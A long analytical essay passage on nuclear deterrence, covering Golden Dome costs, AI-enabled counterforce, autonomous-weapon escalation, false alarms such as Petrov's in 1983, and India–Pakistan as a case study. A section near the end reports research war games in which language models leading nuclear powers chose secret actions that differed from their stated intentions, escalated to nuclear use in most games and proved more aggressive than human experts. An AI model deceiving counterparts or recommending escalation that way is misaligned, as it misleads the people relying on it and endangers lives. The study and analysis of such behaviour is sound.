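Cost estimates differ widely. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system meeting the goals of Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, $743 billion of this would pay for 7,800 space interceptors, enough to engage ten missiles at once. About 1,600 would need replacing every year, because air resistance brings down satellites in such low orbits within about five years. Without the space interceptors, the total would fall to $448 billion, Defense One (2026) reports. Guetlein has told Congress that he won't buy them if they are unaffordable, so the two estimates may describe different systems.

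Funding is uncertain even for the smaller version. The Pentagon requested most of the program's 2027 funding through a special budget bill that Congress may never pass. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators have instead proposed about $9.8 billion in ordinary funding and want an independent cost estimate.

In a joint statement in May 2025, China and Russia called Trump's missile defence project deeply destabilising. His order also asked for ways to defeat missiles before launch, which gave them a specific reason to connect the project with a first strike.

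Their practical responses began long before Golden Dome. In 2019 Gomez described both countries as developing gliding warheads that are harder to intercept, and as planning to attack American radars and satellites early in a war. He did not think either was trying to overwhelm the defences with numbers, though China's arsenal has grown a great deal since. A larger arsenal may be the least dangerous of these responses in a crisis. Gomez argues that a state with more warheads can lose a few launchers in a conventional war without fearing for its whole deterrent. Attacks on warning satellites, however, create the entanglement that worries Acton.

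Space interceptors would also be tempting targets. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study by a US weapons laboratory, which found that small anti-satellite missiles would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors in orbit.

### Decoys and empty magazines

The American Physical Society studied defence against one North Korean missile or a salvo of ten, a much easier problem than the one Golden Dome is meant to solve. It still concluded that American capabilities are low and will probably stay low for the next 15 years.

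The main difficulty is telling warheads from decoys. In space a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and an enemy can hide the warhead inside a balloon too. The homeland system would fire four or five interceptors at each object it cannot rule out, so its 44 interceptors would be enough for about nine to eleven objects. They would just cover the 7.6 survivors in the stronger case if there were no decoys. If each survivor carried one convincing decoy, the interceptors would cover only about two-thirds of the objects.

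A first strike reduces the number of missiles, but any that survive still carry their decoys. A single surviving missile could also blind the defence's radars. According to the American Physical Society, a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres across, which would block many radars. The table at the start of this section therefore probably overstates how well the attacker's defence would work, because it assumes the same interception rate against the surviving missiles as against one warhead on a test range. Better software might help distinguish decoys from warheads, but only if the sensors record some difference between them.

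The 2026 war with Iran tested the combination of attacking launchers and intercepting missiles. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran remains a stubborn foe after absorbing massive US-Israeli attacks* (2026) reports that, by the American count, Iran's ballistic-missile fire had fallen 86% within days and 90% a few weeks into the war. Yet about 40% of Iran's salvos across the region were still getting through.

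If those percentages held for the 40 launchers, four missiles would be fired and 1.6 would arrive. This comparison is generous to the attacker, because Iran's fire fell only after the first day, and by then a nuclear state might already have fired everything it had left. The 40% also includes cheap drones, so it is not a failure rate for missile interceptors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* also warns that successes against Iranian missiles are not evidence that Golden Dome would work.

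The war also used up interceptors faster than factories could replace them. Tom Karako, a missile-defence specialist at CSIS, said the United States was "vaporizing billions of dollars" of scarce weapons. Army Times' *Trump's Golden Dome missile shield estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that the need to replace these weapons may delay Golden Dome.

An interceptor shortage could make a first strike either more or less likely. A state with empty magazines can expect less help from interception after a first strike, so its F rises and it has more reason to wait. But a state that still has interceptors and is using them up every day may think its best chance to strike is now. Analysts should therefore track how quickly the stock is shrinking as well as its size.

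### Defending the forces that retaliate

Missile defence can also make a first strike less attractive if it protects the weapons that would be used to retaliate. A defence that saves only half the silos is still effective because the surviving missiles can be used to retaliate, whereas a city defence that stops only half the warheads has failed.

The defender also has an advantage at silos. Suppose an attacker sends two warheads at each of 100 silos, and the defender has 50 interceptors that each work 70% of the time. The defender secretly uses them to protect 25 silos, with one interceptor for each incoming warhead. Both interceptions succeed at about half of these silos, so about 12 missiles survive. To be sure of getting a warhead through to each of the 25, the attacker needs a third warhead for each. Since it does not know which silos are protected, it has to send another 100 warheads,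 one for every silo.

Defending missile silos lowers the defender's S and raises the attacker's F in the threshold rule. The United States briefly defended silos in North Dakota in 1975 and 1976. Defending command posts should have a similar effect, because leaders who expect to survive a surprise attack have less need to launch on warning or to pre-delegate authority. Golden Dome's first stage comes close to this kind of defence.

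Rivals will accept this reasoning only if the defence cannot also protect cities. Short-range interceptors beside remote silos cannot protect cities, but interceptors in Alaska can cover most of the country, so Moscow and Beijing have little reason to care which part Washington says it is defending. The least controversial defences are the guns and jammers that stop small drones at bomber bases, because they cannot shoot down a rival's ballistic missiles. Ukraine's raid on Russia's bombers showed that they are badly needed.

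Gomez recommended something close to this division in 2019. He would keep the defences against shorter-range missiles, which protect bases and troops abroad, and cap the homeland system at 64 interceptors. Under that cap, a very small nuclear power would still face the problem that the table shows with 15 interceptors, but the system would matter little to Russia.

### A large lead in AI

If finding launchers, destroying them and intercepting the missiles fired by the survivors each worked 90% of the time, the chance that no warhead arrives would be 46%, compared with 0.02% without interception. A country with much better AI than its rivals might improve all three at once, which is why some writers think such a lead could end nuclear deterrence.

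In *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani considered whether AI could help a country find and destroy enemy launchers and submarines, disable the enemy's command system, and intercept whatever the enemy still managed to fire. They doubted that such a strategy would succeed soon, because the targeted states can take countermeasures and no leader is likely to have the near-certainty of success that an attacker needs.

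Others are less sceptical. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. Weaker countries would then struggle to produce countermeasures quickly enough.

Cheaper hardware would substantially reduce the cost of space interceptors, because launching them accounts for less than 5% of the CBO's total. At a tenth of the price, the system that can engage ten missiles at once would cost about $74 billion instead of $743 billion. Engaging all 110 missiles in China's densest silo field at once would take roughly 11 times as many interceptors, or about $800 billion even at the lower price. If a first strike left only ten of those missiles, the cost would fall back to $74 billion. CSIS's estimate that at most 22 Chinese mobile launchers would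 survive an American strike suggests that the smaller system is closer to what an attacker would need.

The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a similar view of the combination. It argues that a first strike or a missile defence is unlikely to succeed alone, but that a defence might intercept the missiles that a first strike missed. It gives several reasons for doubt, however. Even a rich country would need years to build the defence, and its rival could use that time to add warheads or sabotage the work. A missile defence also would not stop nuclear torpedoes, stealth bombers or smuggled bombs.

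Countermeasures can also be cheap. In the model Stein and colleagues use, the defender needs about five times as many satellites if a missile burns for 100 seconds instead of 190, assuming the interceptors travel at 4 kilometres a second and fire after 30 seconds. A faster-burning missile carries less, but a state that only needs to deliver a few warheads can accept that.

Slow adoption may be the biggest obstacle. Perry World House argues that armed forces absorb AI much more slowly than the technology improves. A laboratory lead of several months would not be enough, because the country would need working sensors, munitions and interceptors before its rival could adapt. The sceptics are therefore probably right about the United States and China, which both have strong AI industries. Their case is weaker for North Korea or Pakistan, which have small arsenals and would depend on others for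 advanced AI.

A country that expects to fall behind has a reason to act before any of this equipment works. If its leaders believe, rightly or wrongly, that their deterrent will be worthless in five years, they may decide to launch a preventive strike on the unfinished satellites, or even start a preventive war, while they can still retaliate.

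## Speed, error and unintended escalation

A nuclear war could also begin without either government weighing attack against waiting and choosing to attack. A sensor could report an attack that isn't happening, a weapon could respond automatically, and the enemy could mistake that response for the start of a first strike. The enemy might then fire its missiles, believing it was defending itself.

Suppose two states keep armed drones near each other's coasts during a crisis. One drone's software misclassifies sunlight on the water as a missile launch, and the drone fires at the nearest radar. The radar's owner knows only that it has lost a sensor when it most needs one, which could raise its estimate of the probability of an attack from 10% to 50%.

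Autonomy mostly affects how often a false signal leads to a shot. Suppose 100 false signals occur during a month of crisis, crews fire in response to one in a hundred of them, and the rival mistakes one in twenty of those shots for a first strike. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 5%. If software fires in response to one false signal in ten because there is no time for a second check, the chance rises to 39%. Leaders on the other side still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they are far more likely to face that decision because of an error.

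### Opposing swarms and the flash crash

Altmann and Sauer describe how unintended escalation might occur between two swarms of autonomous weapons deployed close together in a severe crisis. A swarm that responds too slowly may be destroyed, so its software has a fraction of a second to dodge or counter-attack when it detects signs of an attack. A glint of sunlight, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could start the shooting. Neither side can test the encounter beforehand, because neither will share its software with the other.

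Programs already interact this way in business. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers used software that set each price based on the other. One program priced its copy slightly below the other seller's, and the second priced its copy about 27% above the first. Each rule was harmless alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% every round. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million in about 52 rounds. The real increase took weeks, and one of the sellers eventually noticed, but at a tenth of a second per round, 52 rounds would take about five seconds.

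The same arithmetic applies to swarms. If two opposing swarms each fire 0.9 shots for every shot they receive, the exchange dies out. If one of them fires 1.2 instead, the exchange grows by 8% each round, because 0.9 × 1.2 is 1.08. A cautious state can therefore still end up in a runaway exchange, and it can't calculate the danger without knowing how many shots the enemy will fire for each one it receives.

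Altmann and Sauer's main comparison is with the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled trades made at the most absurd prices.

The traders all used exchanges that could stop everyone at once, under regulators that could enforce the rules, but no authority can pause the navies of two rival states, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis lets leaders explain an accident, but only at the speed of human conversation.

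In another respect the comparison exaggerates the danger. A trading program can buy and sell the same contract thousands of times, while an exploding drone can attack only once. Two swarms would soon run out of drones or ammunition, and neither could launch a nuclear missile. The flash crash is good evidence that a shooting incident could start and grow before anyone understood it, but much weaker evidence that the incident would lead to nuclear war. That would still require people to misread the incident or a swarm to hit something that nuclear forces depend on.

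However, a conflict involving autonomous weapons may be harder to stop than to start. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) warns that fighting at machine speed would leave leaders little time to exchange messages or look for a way to end the conflict. If one side held its fire to signal restraint, the other side's weapons might attack if they were programmed to exploit every opening.

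### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a malfunction, and he was right. The satellites' sensors had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket flames.

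Petrov had no better data than the computer, but he knew things its program did not take into account. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew the system was new, and he did not trust it. Ground radars showed nothing. Even so, he later said he had never been sure and had thought the odds were about even.

Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine in September. That may be too strong, because Petrov could not launch anything himself and his superiors could have waited for radar confirmation. But they were unusually nervous that autumn, partly because of a computer program called VRYAN. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), Soviet officials used VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike and fed it mainly data that fitted their suspicions. The resulting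 bias contributed to a scare that November, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

A future officer in Petrov's position might find it harder to reject a computer's warning because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement or other evidence. Horowitz cites experiments in which people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

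Better software can make the whole warning system worse if operators trust it too much. Suppose an old system raises ten false alarms a decade and its sceptical operators catch nine, so one gets through. A new system raises only four, but its operators trust it more and catch only half, so two get through. Developers would also struggle to prove that the new system was better. As Horowitz points out, there is no large collection of data on real nuclear attacks, so they would have to train it on simulated ones.

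### What the fear of a fast strike leads to

Suppose a missile from a submarine takes ten minutes to arrive. If detecting and assessing it takes four minutes, and sending the order and launching a response takes three more, the leader has three minutes to decide. A state that expects that an attack would destroy its missiles or kill its leaders may not want its deterrent to depend on those three minutes.

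A nuclear-armed state can prepare to launch on warning, before an attack lands, or pre-delegate authority so that its forces can retaliate even if the leader is dead or out of reach. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. The danger of delegation is that a commander whose radio has failed for an ordinary reason may think the government has been destroyed. A third option is to automate retaliation, so that neither a leader nor an officer has to give the order.

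All three make a deliberate disarming strike less attractive, because the attacker can expect retaliation even if the strike goes well. They also create more ways for an error to cause a launch. If launch on warning cut the yearly risk of a deliberate attack from 1% to 0.5%, it would still increase the overall risk if the yearly chance of a false alarm triggering a launch were above 0.5%.

The Soviet Union came closest to automated retaliation with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could no longer communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to its bunker crew. Special rockets would then broadcast the launch order in flight. Accounts differ on the details, and Horowitz notes disagreement over whether the system was ever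 fully deployed.

Perimeter was in one way safer than launch on warning. It needed signs of an actual nuclear explosion, so the false alarm of 1983 would not have been enough to activate the later steps. A leader who trusted it could also wait out a doubtful warning, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved real. The danger was that it might respond to a single explosion, perhaps an accident with one of the Soviet Union's own warheads, if communications also failed.

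Horowitz thinks faster conventional war could push states back towards launch on warning and pre-delegation, because leaders might fear losing too quickly to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. Hypersonic missiles create similar pressure, but he thinks AI adds a particular danger because people in a hurry may also rely on the software instead of their own judgement.

### Automated nuclear threats

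Perimeter was meant for retaliation, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state could also use automation offensively, to deter others from helping a country it has invaded. A threat of nuclear war is usually hard to believe in this situation because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer would carry it out anyway, unless someone had programmed it to take that into account. Schelling compared this kind of bargaining to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car.

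Their 2025 paper tested the idea in Britain with a story set in 2030. Russia invades Estonia, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Everyone first read a vague version of the warning. In a second version, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries. Some respondents read that Russian AI would launch automatically if warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, while others read the same threat without automation.

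Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on two samples of the public and then on members of Parliament, who read both explicit versions in random order.

| Sample | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of Russian nuclear use | Effect on support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Raised it by 12 percentage points | Lowered it |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Raised it | No clear effect |
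| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No clear effect (39.1% against 38.5%) | Lowered it by about 9 percentage points |

In the first sample, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the non-automated threat. The second experiment was a harder test because it dropped the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz report in their 2026 article that automation made the threats more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the first sample clearly showed both effects. The lawmakers' answers are the most relevant because lawmakers are closest to the people who would decide. They thought a launch was no more likely when a computer controlled it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the lawmakers may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to explain to voters why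 they had given way to a machine.

The experiment also asked respondents whether they supported defending Estonia, but not whether they supported destroying the Russian launch system first, the response that matters most for crisis stability. A government that believes an enemy computer may fire by mistake has a higher estimate of p, which is a reason to back down but also a reason to strike. Members of the public in the first sample put the risk of an accidental launch more than 13 percentage points higher when the system was automated, while the lawmakers saw no clear difference.

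### War games with people

RAND's 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* reported on a war game in which China, the United States and American allies all had large numbers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation has published an account of the moves.

The United States opened the game with a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier, which had little effect. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. China only watched. A Chinese AI system then directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. After the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded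 by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. China then fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa account, misunderstanding seems to have mattered more than speed. The American players could not tell what the one-ship blockade was for. China may have thought it safe to attack unmanned ships and aircraft because nobody would die, but its opponents treated those attacks as intolerable. The sinking of the submarine and the missile attack look like deliberate retaliation.

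RAND inferred that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because losing machines creates less pressure for revenge. It is most likely when machines make the decisions and people die. The allies were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second, which left the allies mostly reacting while China chose when to escalate. A commander who fears losing the initiative may therefore hand more decisions to machines, despite warnings that this is dangerous.

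One game can show that a sequence of events is possible, but not how often it would happen. A different group of players might have ignored the cargo ship. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used a design better suited to measuring an effect, a randomised trial of crisis simulations run in early 2023. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the trial varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI. Randomisation helps separate the effect of that knowledge from the habits of a particular group, although even experienced players know that no real city is at risk.

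### War games between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the human players with three language models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

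At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models never chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It was usually restrained in its four games without a deadline and lost them all, but it won six of its eight games with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in the same direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. A model that seems cautious in a test without a deadline could still give aggressive advice to a leader who has ten minutes to decide.

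Payne also built accidents into the game. An action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into a more extreme one, and only the side that suffered the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and an accident escalated it to all-out war. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had described its planned strikes as "strictly limited" to military targets.

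Those two cases resemble unintended escalation more closely than anything in RAND's game, but the rules made them likely. Payne chose the accident rate himself, since nobody knows the real one. The rules also gave territory to whichever side escalated further on each turn, and a large enough lead won the game. Real leaders don't win by launching more nuclear weapons if their own cities are then destroyed. The high rate of nuclear use is therefore weak evidence of how often an AI adviser would recommend using nuclear weapons in a real crisis.

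Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. AI companies have since released much stronger models. He adds that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. He sees the games mainly as a way to explore crises and to learn how AI reasoning differs from human reasoning.

In an earlier experiment, 214 national security experts and a set of language models played through the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and that the wording of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. These findings are a good reason not to use the models as stand-ins for real leaders. They also point to a risk for governments that use models as advisers, because the staff who write the question may influence the answer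 without meaning to.

### Would armed forces take such risks?

Horowitz doubts that states would readily automate decisions to escalate. Officers want their weapons to work, so they test equipment strictly, and the difficulty of proving that AI is reliable has slowed its adoption in the American military. Many warnings about AI assume instead that armed forces will install systems that fail. Leaders also like to keep control over escalation, so they have little reason to let a program decide on nuclear war. Horowitz adds that states already plan for nuclear use under extreme time pressure and during conventional defeat, so faster warfare would not be an entirely new problem.

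He also argues that algorithms could reduce error, since tired, angry and badly trained people make mistakes too. Faster detection could give leaders more time. In the ten-minute example, software that cut detection and assessment from four minutes to one would double the leader's time from three minutes to six. Leaders could use the extra minutes to check whether an alarm was false, if officials did not decide sooner just because the software was faster.

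His central argument is that a state that is sure of its second strike has little reason to automate its launch decisions. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be more tempted. He also suspects that dictators may like automation because it reduces their dependence on soldiers who might disobey or turn against them.

Horowitz expects the danger to change as people gain experience with AI. Automation bias is most dangerous at first, when people overrate a new technology. After some failures they may trust it too little, and could then ignore a good system that would have exposed a false alarm. Eventually their trust should match its performance. Training can help them get there sooner, and a little excess doubt about missile-warning software may be useful.

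The argument about reliability is the weakest part of Horowitz's case. The US Army wanted its Patriot batteries to work in 2003, but they still shot down two friendly aircraft in conditions for which the Army had not properly prepared their crews. A nuclear warning system would face a similar problem, because nobody can test it in a real nuclear crisis. The argument about confidence is stronger, but better methods of finding launchers would reduce a state's confidence in its second strike, so one country's progress in counterforce could push its rival towards the automation that Horowitz considers dangerous.

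So far, the Pentagon's priorities seem to support him. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisited their assessment from two years earlier and found that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat". Some work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. But the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, and it used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran.

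This is good news about launch decisions, but it does much less to prevent accidents that begin with a false signal and a conventional weapon. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step with much work still to do. Horowitz lists Britain, China, France and the United States as having said that they will keep AI out of key decisions on nuclear weapons, but he does not list Russia, which inherited the Soviet arsenal and the experience of building Perimeter.

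## The method applied to India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that at the start of 2025 India had about 180 warheads and Pakistan about 170. In May 2025 they attacked each other's air bases with missiles and drones. No other two nuclear states have fought each other with missiles and drones, so this pair is the best available test of the method.

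### Doctrine

In its nuclear doctrine, published in 2003, India promises not to use nuclear weapons first and threatens massive retaliation for any nuclear attack on India or on Indian forces anywhere. The pledge was never absolute, because India keeps the option of a nuclear reply to chemical or biological attack.

The political scientists Clary and Narang argued in *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019) that India is developing options to destroy Pakistan's longer-range nuclear weapons. They trace this to a problem India has never solved, which is that any attack painful enough to deter Pakistan's army might provoke nuclear use. India held back for this reason after gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a very short-range nuclear missile for use against invading Indian troops.

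Few believe an Indian leader would respond to a Nasr launch by killing millions of Pakistani civilians. A small nuclear reply would leave Pakistan able to destroy Indian cities. Destroying Pakistan's long-range weapons would avoid both problems, if it worked. Clary and Narang point out that India has bought more accurate and responsive missiles, and more surveillance and missile defence, than retaliation against cities requires. They also cite officials who think India could strike on warning of an imminent Pakistani launch without breaking its pledge. India could therefore adopt preemption without announcing any change.

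Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, answered an earlier version of this argument in 2017. Much of the evidence for it came from a book by Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser. Krepon noted that Menon defends no first use in the book and calls a first-strike doctrine destabilising, and that India's nuclear hawks have had little influence on policy. But Menon also wrote that "circumstances are conceivable in which India might find it useful to strike first", giving the example of a nuclear state whose launch was certain and imminent. Krepon admitted that with such an exception India would have no pledge at all. In August 2019 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that the future of the no-first-use policy would depend on circumstances.

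India's purchases do not settle the argument over its intentions. Its spending on finding launchers is weaker evidence than South Korea's, because the satellites and missiles that would help against Pakistan also help against China, India's second nuclear rival. India probably has some counterforce options, but nobody outside its government knows whether it plans to use them first.

Pakistan has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. It threatens first use mainly to stop an Indian invasion, not to carry out a preemptive strike on India's arsenal. South Asian Voices, a website on the region's security, argues that Pakistan lacks the satellites and ready missiles to attempt such a strike.

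Under the threshold rule, Pakistan has more reason to strike first when it is badly losing a conventional war. Suppose Pakistan would lose 95 in a nuclear war that it started and 100 in one that India started. Going first would save it only 5, and its threshold would be 0.95. If it expected to lose 80 in the conventional war anyway, the threshold would fall to 0.75, and at 90 it would be 0.5.

### Geography

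A ballistic missile would cross between the two countries in less than ten minutes, according to Masood and Baig (2023), in *Potential Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems on Strategic Stability*. Simple physics agrees. Over such short distances, a missile on the path that needs the least speed flies for roughly

√(2R/g) seconds

where R is the distance in metres and g is 9.8. Delhi and Islamabad are about 690 kilometres apart, which gives a little over six minutes. Even 1,500 kilometres takes only about nine.

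In the earlier ten-minute example, detecting an attack and sending an order together took seven minutes. If they took as long here, a leader in either capital would have no time to decide. Neither country is known to have infrared warning satellites, so launch on warning is hardly practical. Pakistan has to rely on hiding and scattering its launchers, or on pre-delegation.

Drones are much slower than missiles. A loitering munition flying at 200 kilometres an hour takes an hour to reach a target 200 kilometres inside Pakistan, while India's supersonic BrahMos cruise missile takes about four minutes. The time pressure in South Asia comes from short distances and fast missiles, and would exist without autonomous weapons.

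It also leaves no room to correct a mistake. On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos, which crashed about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan and killed nobody. FAS's *Flying Under The Radar* notes that the missile does not appear to have a self-destruct mechanism, so its crew could not stop it. India first commented publicly two days later. Pakistan did not retaliate, but a single missile fired in peacetime is easy to take for an accident, and it would have been much harder to recognize as one during the May 2025 fighting.

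### Forces in 2026

Very few of the weapons on either side choose their own targets. India's radar-hunting Harpy is the clearest example of one that does. The newer Harop can search for radars too, but it can also keep an operator in the loop, as Deccan Herald's *Loitering munitions a gamble in the sky* notes. The operator watches through its camera and chooses the target.

| System | India | Pakistan | Who or what picks the target |
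|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-hunting munitions | Harpy, Harop | None confirmed | Harpy: software. Harop: software or an operator |
| Other loitering munitions | SkyStriker, Nagastra-1 | Turkish-designed Yiha | Usually an operator, or coordinates set before launch |
| Large drones | Heron; 31 American MQ-9Bs on order | Turkish TB2, Chinese CH-4 | A remote crew |
| Autonomous combat drones | CATS and SWiFT, still in development | Joint exercises with crewed aircraft | Announced or experimental |
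| Precision missiles | BrahMos, SCALP | Fateh-1 | People, before launch |
| Warning aircraft | A handful | Probably fewer than ten | The crew directs others |
| Missile defence | Russian S-400; a home-built system, unfinished | Air defence only | People or automatic mode; settings are secret |
| Submarines | A few with ballistic missiles | None with ballistic missiles; a nuclear cruise missile tested | The crew, on orders |
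| Anti-satellite weapon | Tested in 2019 | None known | People |

Masood and Baig call SWiFT fully autonomous but also describe it as a technology demonstrator. An analyst who counted it as a deployed weapon would greatly overstate what India can do now.

Clary and Narang thought India would have to destroy perhaps several dozen Pakistani strategic nuclear weapons, which is close to the 40 launchers used earlier. But India is so large that each arriving warhead might destroy a twentieth of what is left of it instead of a tenth. India's threshold for striking first would then be 0.81 instead of 0.92 with the weaker of the two earlier strikes, which leaves 24 launchers on average, and 0.36 instead of 0.54 with the stronger one. Better sensors should therefore make striking first more tempting for a large country than for a small one.

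The weaker strike is much closer to India's present ability but may still overstate it, because India's few radar satellites cannot watch Pakistan's roads continuously. India approved 52 more surveillance satellites in October 2024, and Pakistan has reason to follow those launches more closely than India's purchases of attack drones.

Missile defence adds little so far. The S-400 works mainly against aircraft and cruise missiles, with some ability against shorter-range ballistic missiles. In *India’s Acquisition of Strategic Non-Nuclear Weapons in the Third Nuclear Age*, Khan, Masood and Saqib (2025) worry that a larger system would give India a false sense of invulnerability. This worry is reasonable even if the system stays small.

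They also worry about India's anti-satellite weapon. On March 27, 2019, India destroyed one of its own satellites in low orbit with a missile-defence interceptor. If India shot down Pakistan's satellites, Pakistan would lose images and communications, but its radars and warning aircraft would still work. An Indian general said in July 2025 that China had given Pakistan live information during the fighting. India would have to attack Chinese satellites to cut that off, so the weapon is much less useful against Pakistan than it looks.

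Pakistan's position at sea is improving. On April 30, 2026, it commissioned the first of eight Hangor-class submarines, South Asian Voices reports. If some of these submarines carry nuclear cruise missiles, India would have to find them as well as the launchers on land. *India's $40B Military Modernisation Plan Raises Security Ris* (Shah, 2026) reports that India's latest purchases include more P-8I patrol aircraft. These aircraft also track Chinese submarines, but they add to the danger that India sinks a Pakistani submarine without knowing it is nuclear-armed.

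### The conflict of May 2025

Both governments' accounts need checking. PIB's *Operation SINDOOR* (2025), from the Indian government's press office, states that India carried out all its strikes without losing any assets. Two weeks later General Anil Chauhan, then India's most senior officer, acknowledged that India had lost fighter aircraft on the first day.

| Date | Well established | Claimed by one side |
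|---|---|---|
| April 22 | Gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir | India: Pakistan backed them. Pakistan: it did not |
| May 7 | India struck nine sites and lost some fighters in the air battle | India: the sites were militant camps. Pakistan: India killed civilians and lost at least five jets |
| May 8 | India sent loitering munitions against air-defence radars | India: it disabled a system at Lahore, after Pakistan attacked 15 places overnight. Pakistan: it made no such attack, and shot down 25 Harops |
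| Night of May 8–9 | Drones crossed the border | India: Pakistan sent 300 to 400 to 36 places. Pakistan: it did not |
| May 10 | Indian missiles damaged several air bases, including Nur Khan. Pakistan fired rockets and drones at Indian bases. A ceasefire began that afternoon | India: it suffered little damage. Pakistan: it destroyed important Indian targets, including an S-400 |

Sareen (2025), in *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia*, writes that India damaged eight bases, but his list counts two bases twice under different names (Nur Khan and Chaklala, Jacobabad and Shahbaz). That leaves six, which fits the damage that independent analysts found in satellite images.

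Nur Khan air base is in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. India had conventional military reasons to attack the base, since Pakistan keeps transport and refuelling aircraft there. But the first missiles of a strike on Pakistan's nuclear command might have landed in much the same place.

The reported loss of an early-warning aircraft is less certain. A retired Pakistani air marshal, Masood Akhtar, said that Indian missiles had hit one on the ground at Bholari, where satellite images show a damaged hangar. In August 2025 India's air chief claimed that an S-400 had shot down a large surveillance aircraft from about 300 kilometres. Pakistan has confirmed neither loss. The loss on the ground is quite plausible, but there is much less public evidence for the S-400 claim.

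On the morning of May 10, Pakistan's military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister later said that no meeting had taken place and none was scheduled. No public evidence shows that Pakistan moved a nuclear weapon. The announcement may have been a signal to Washington as much as to Delhi.

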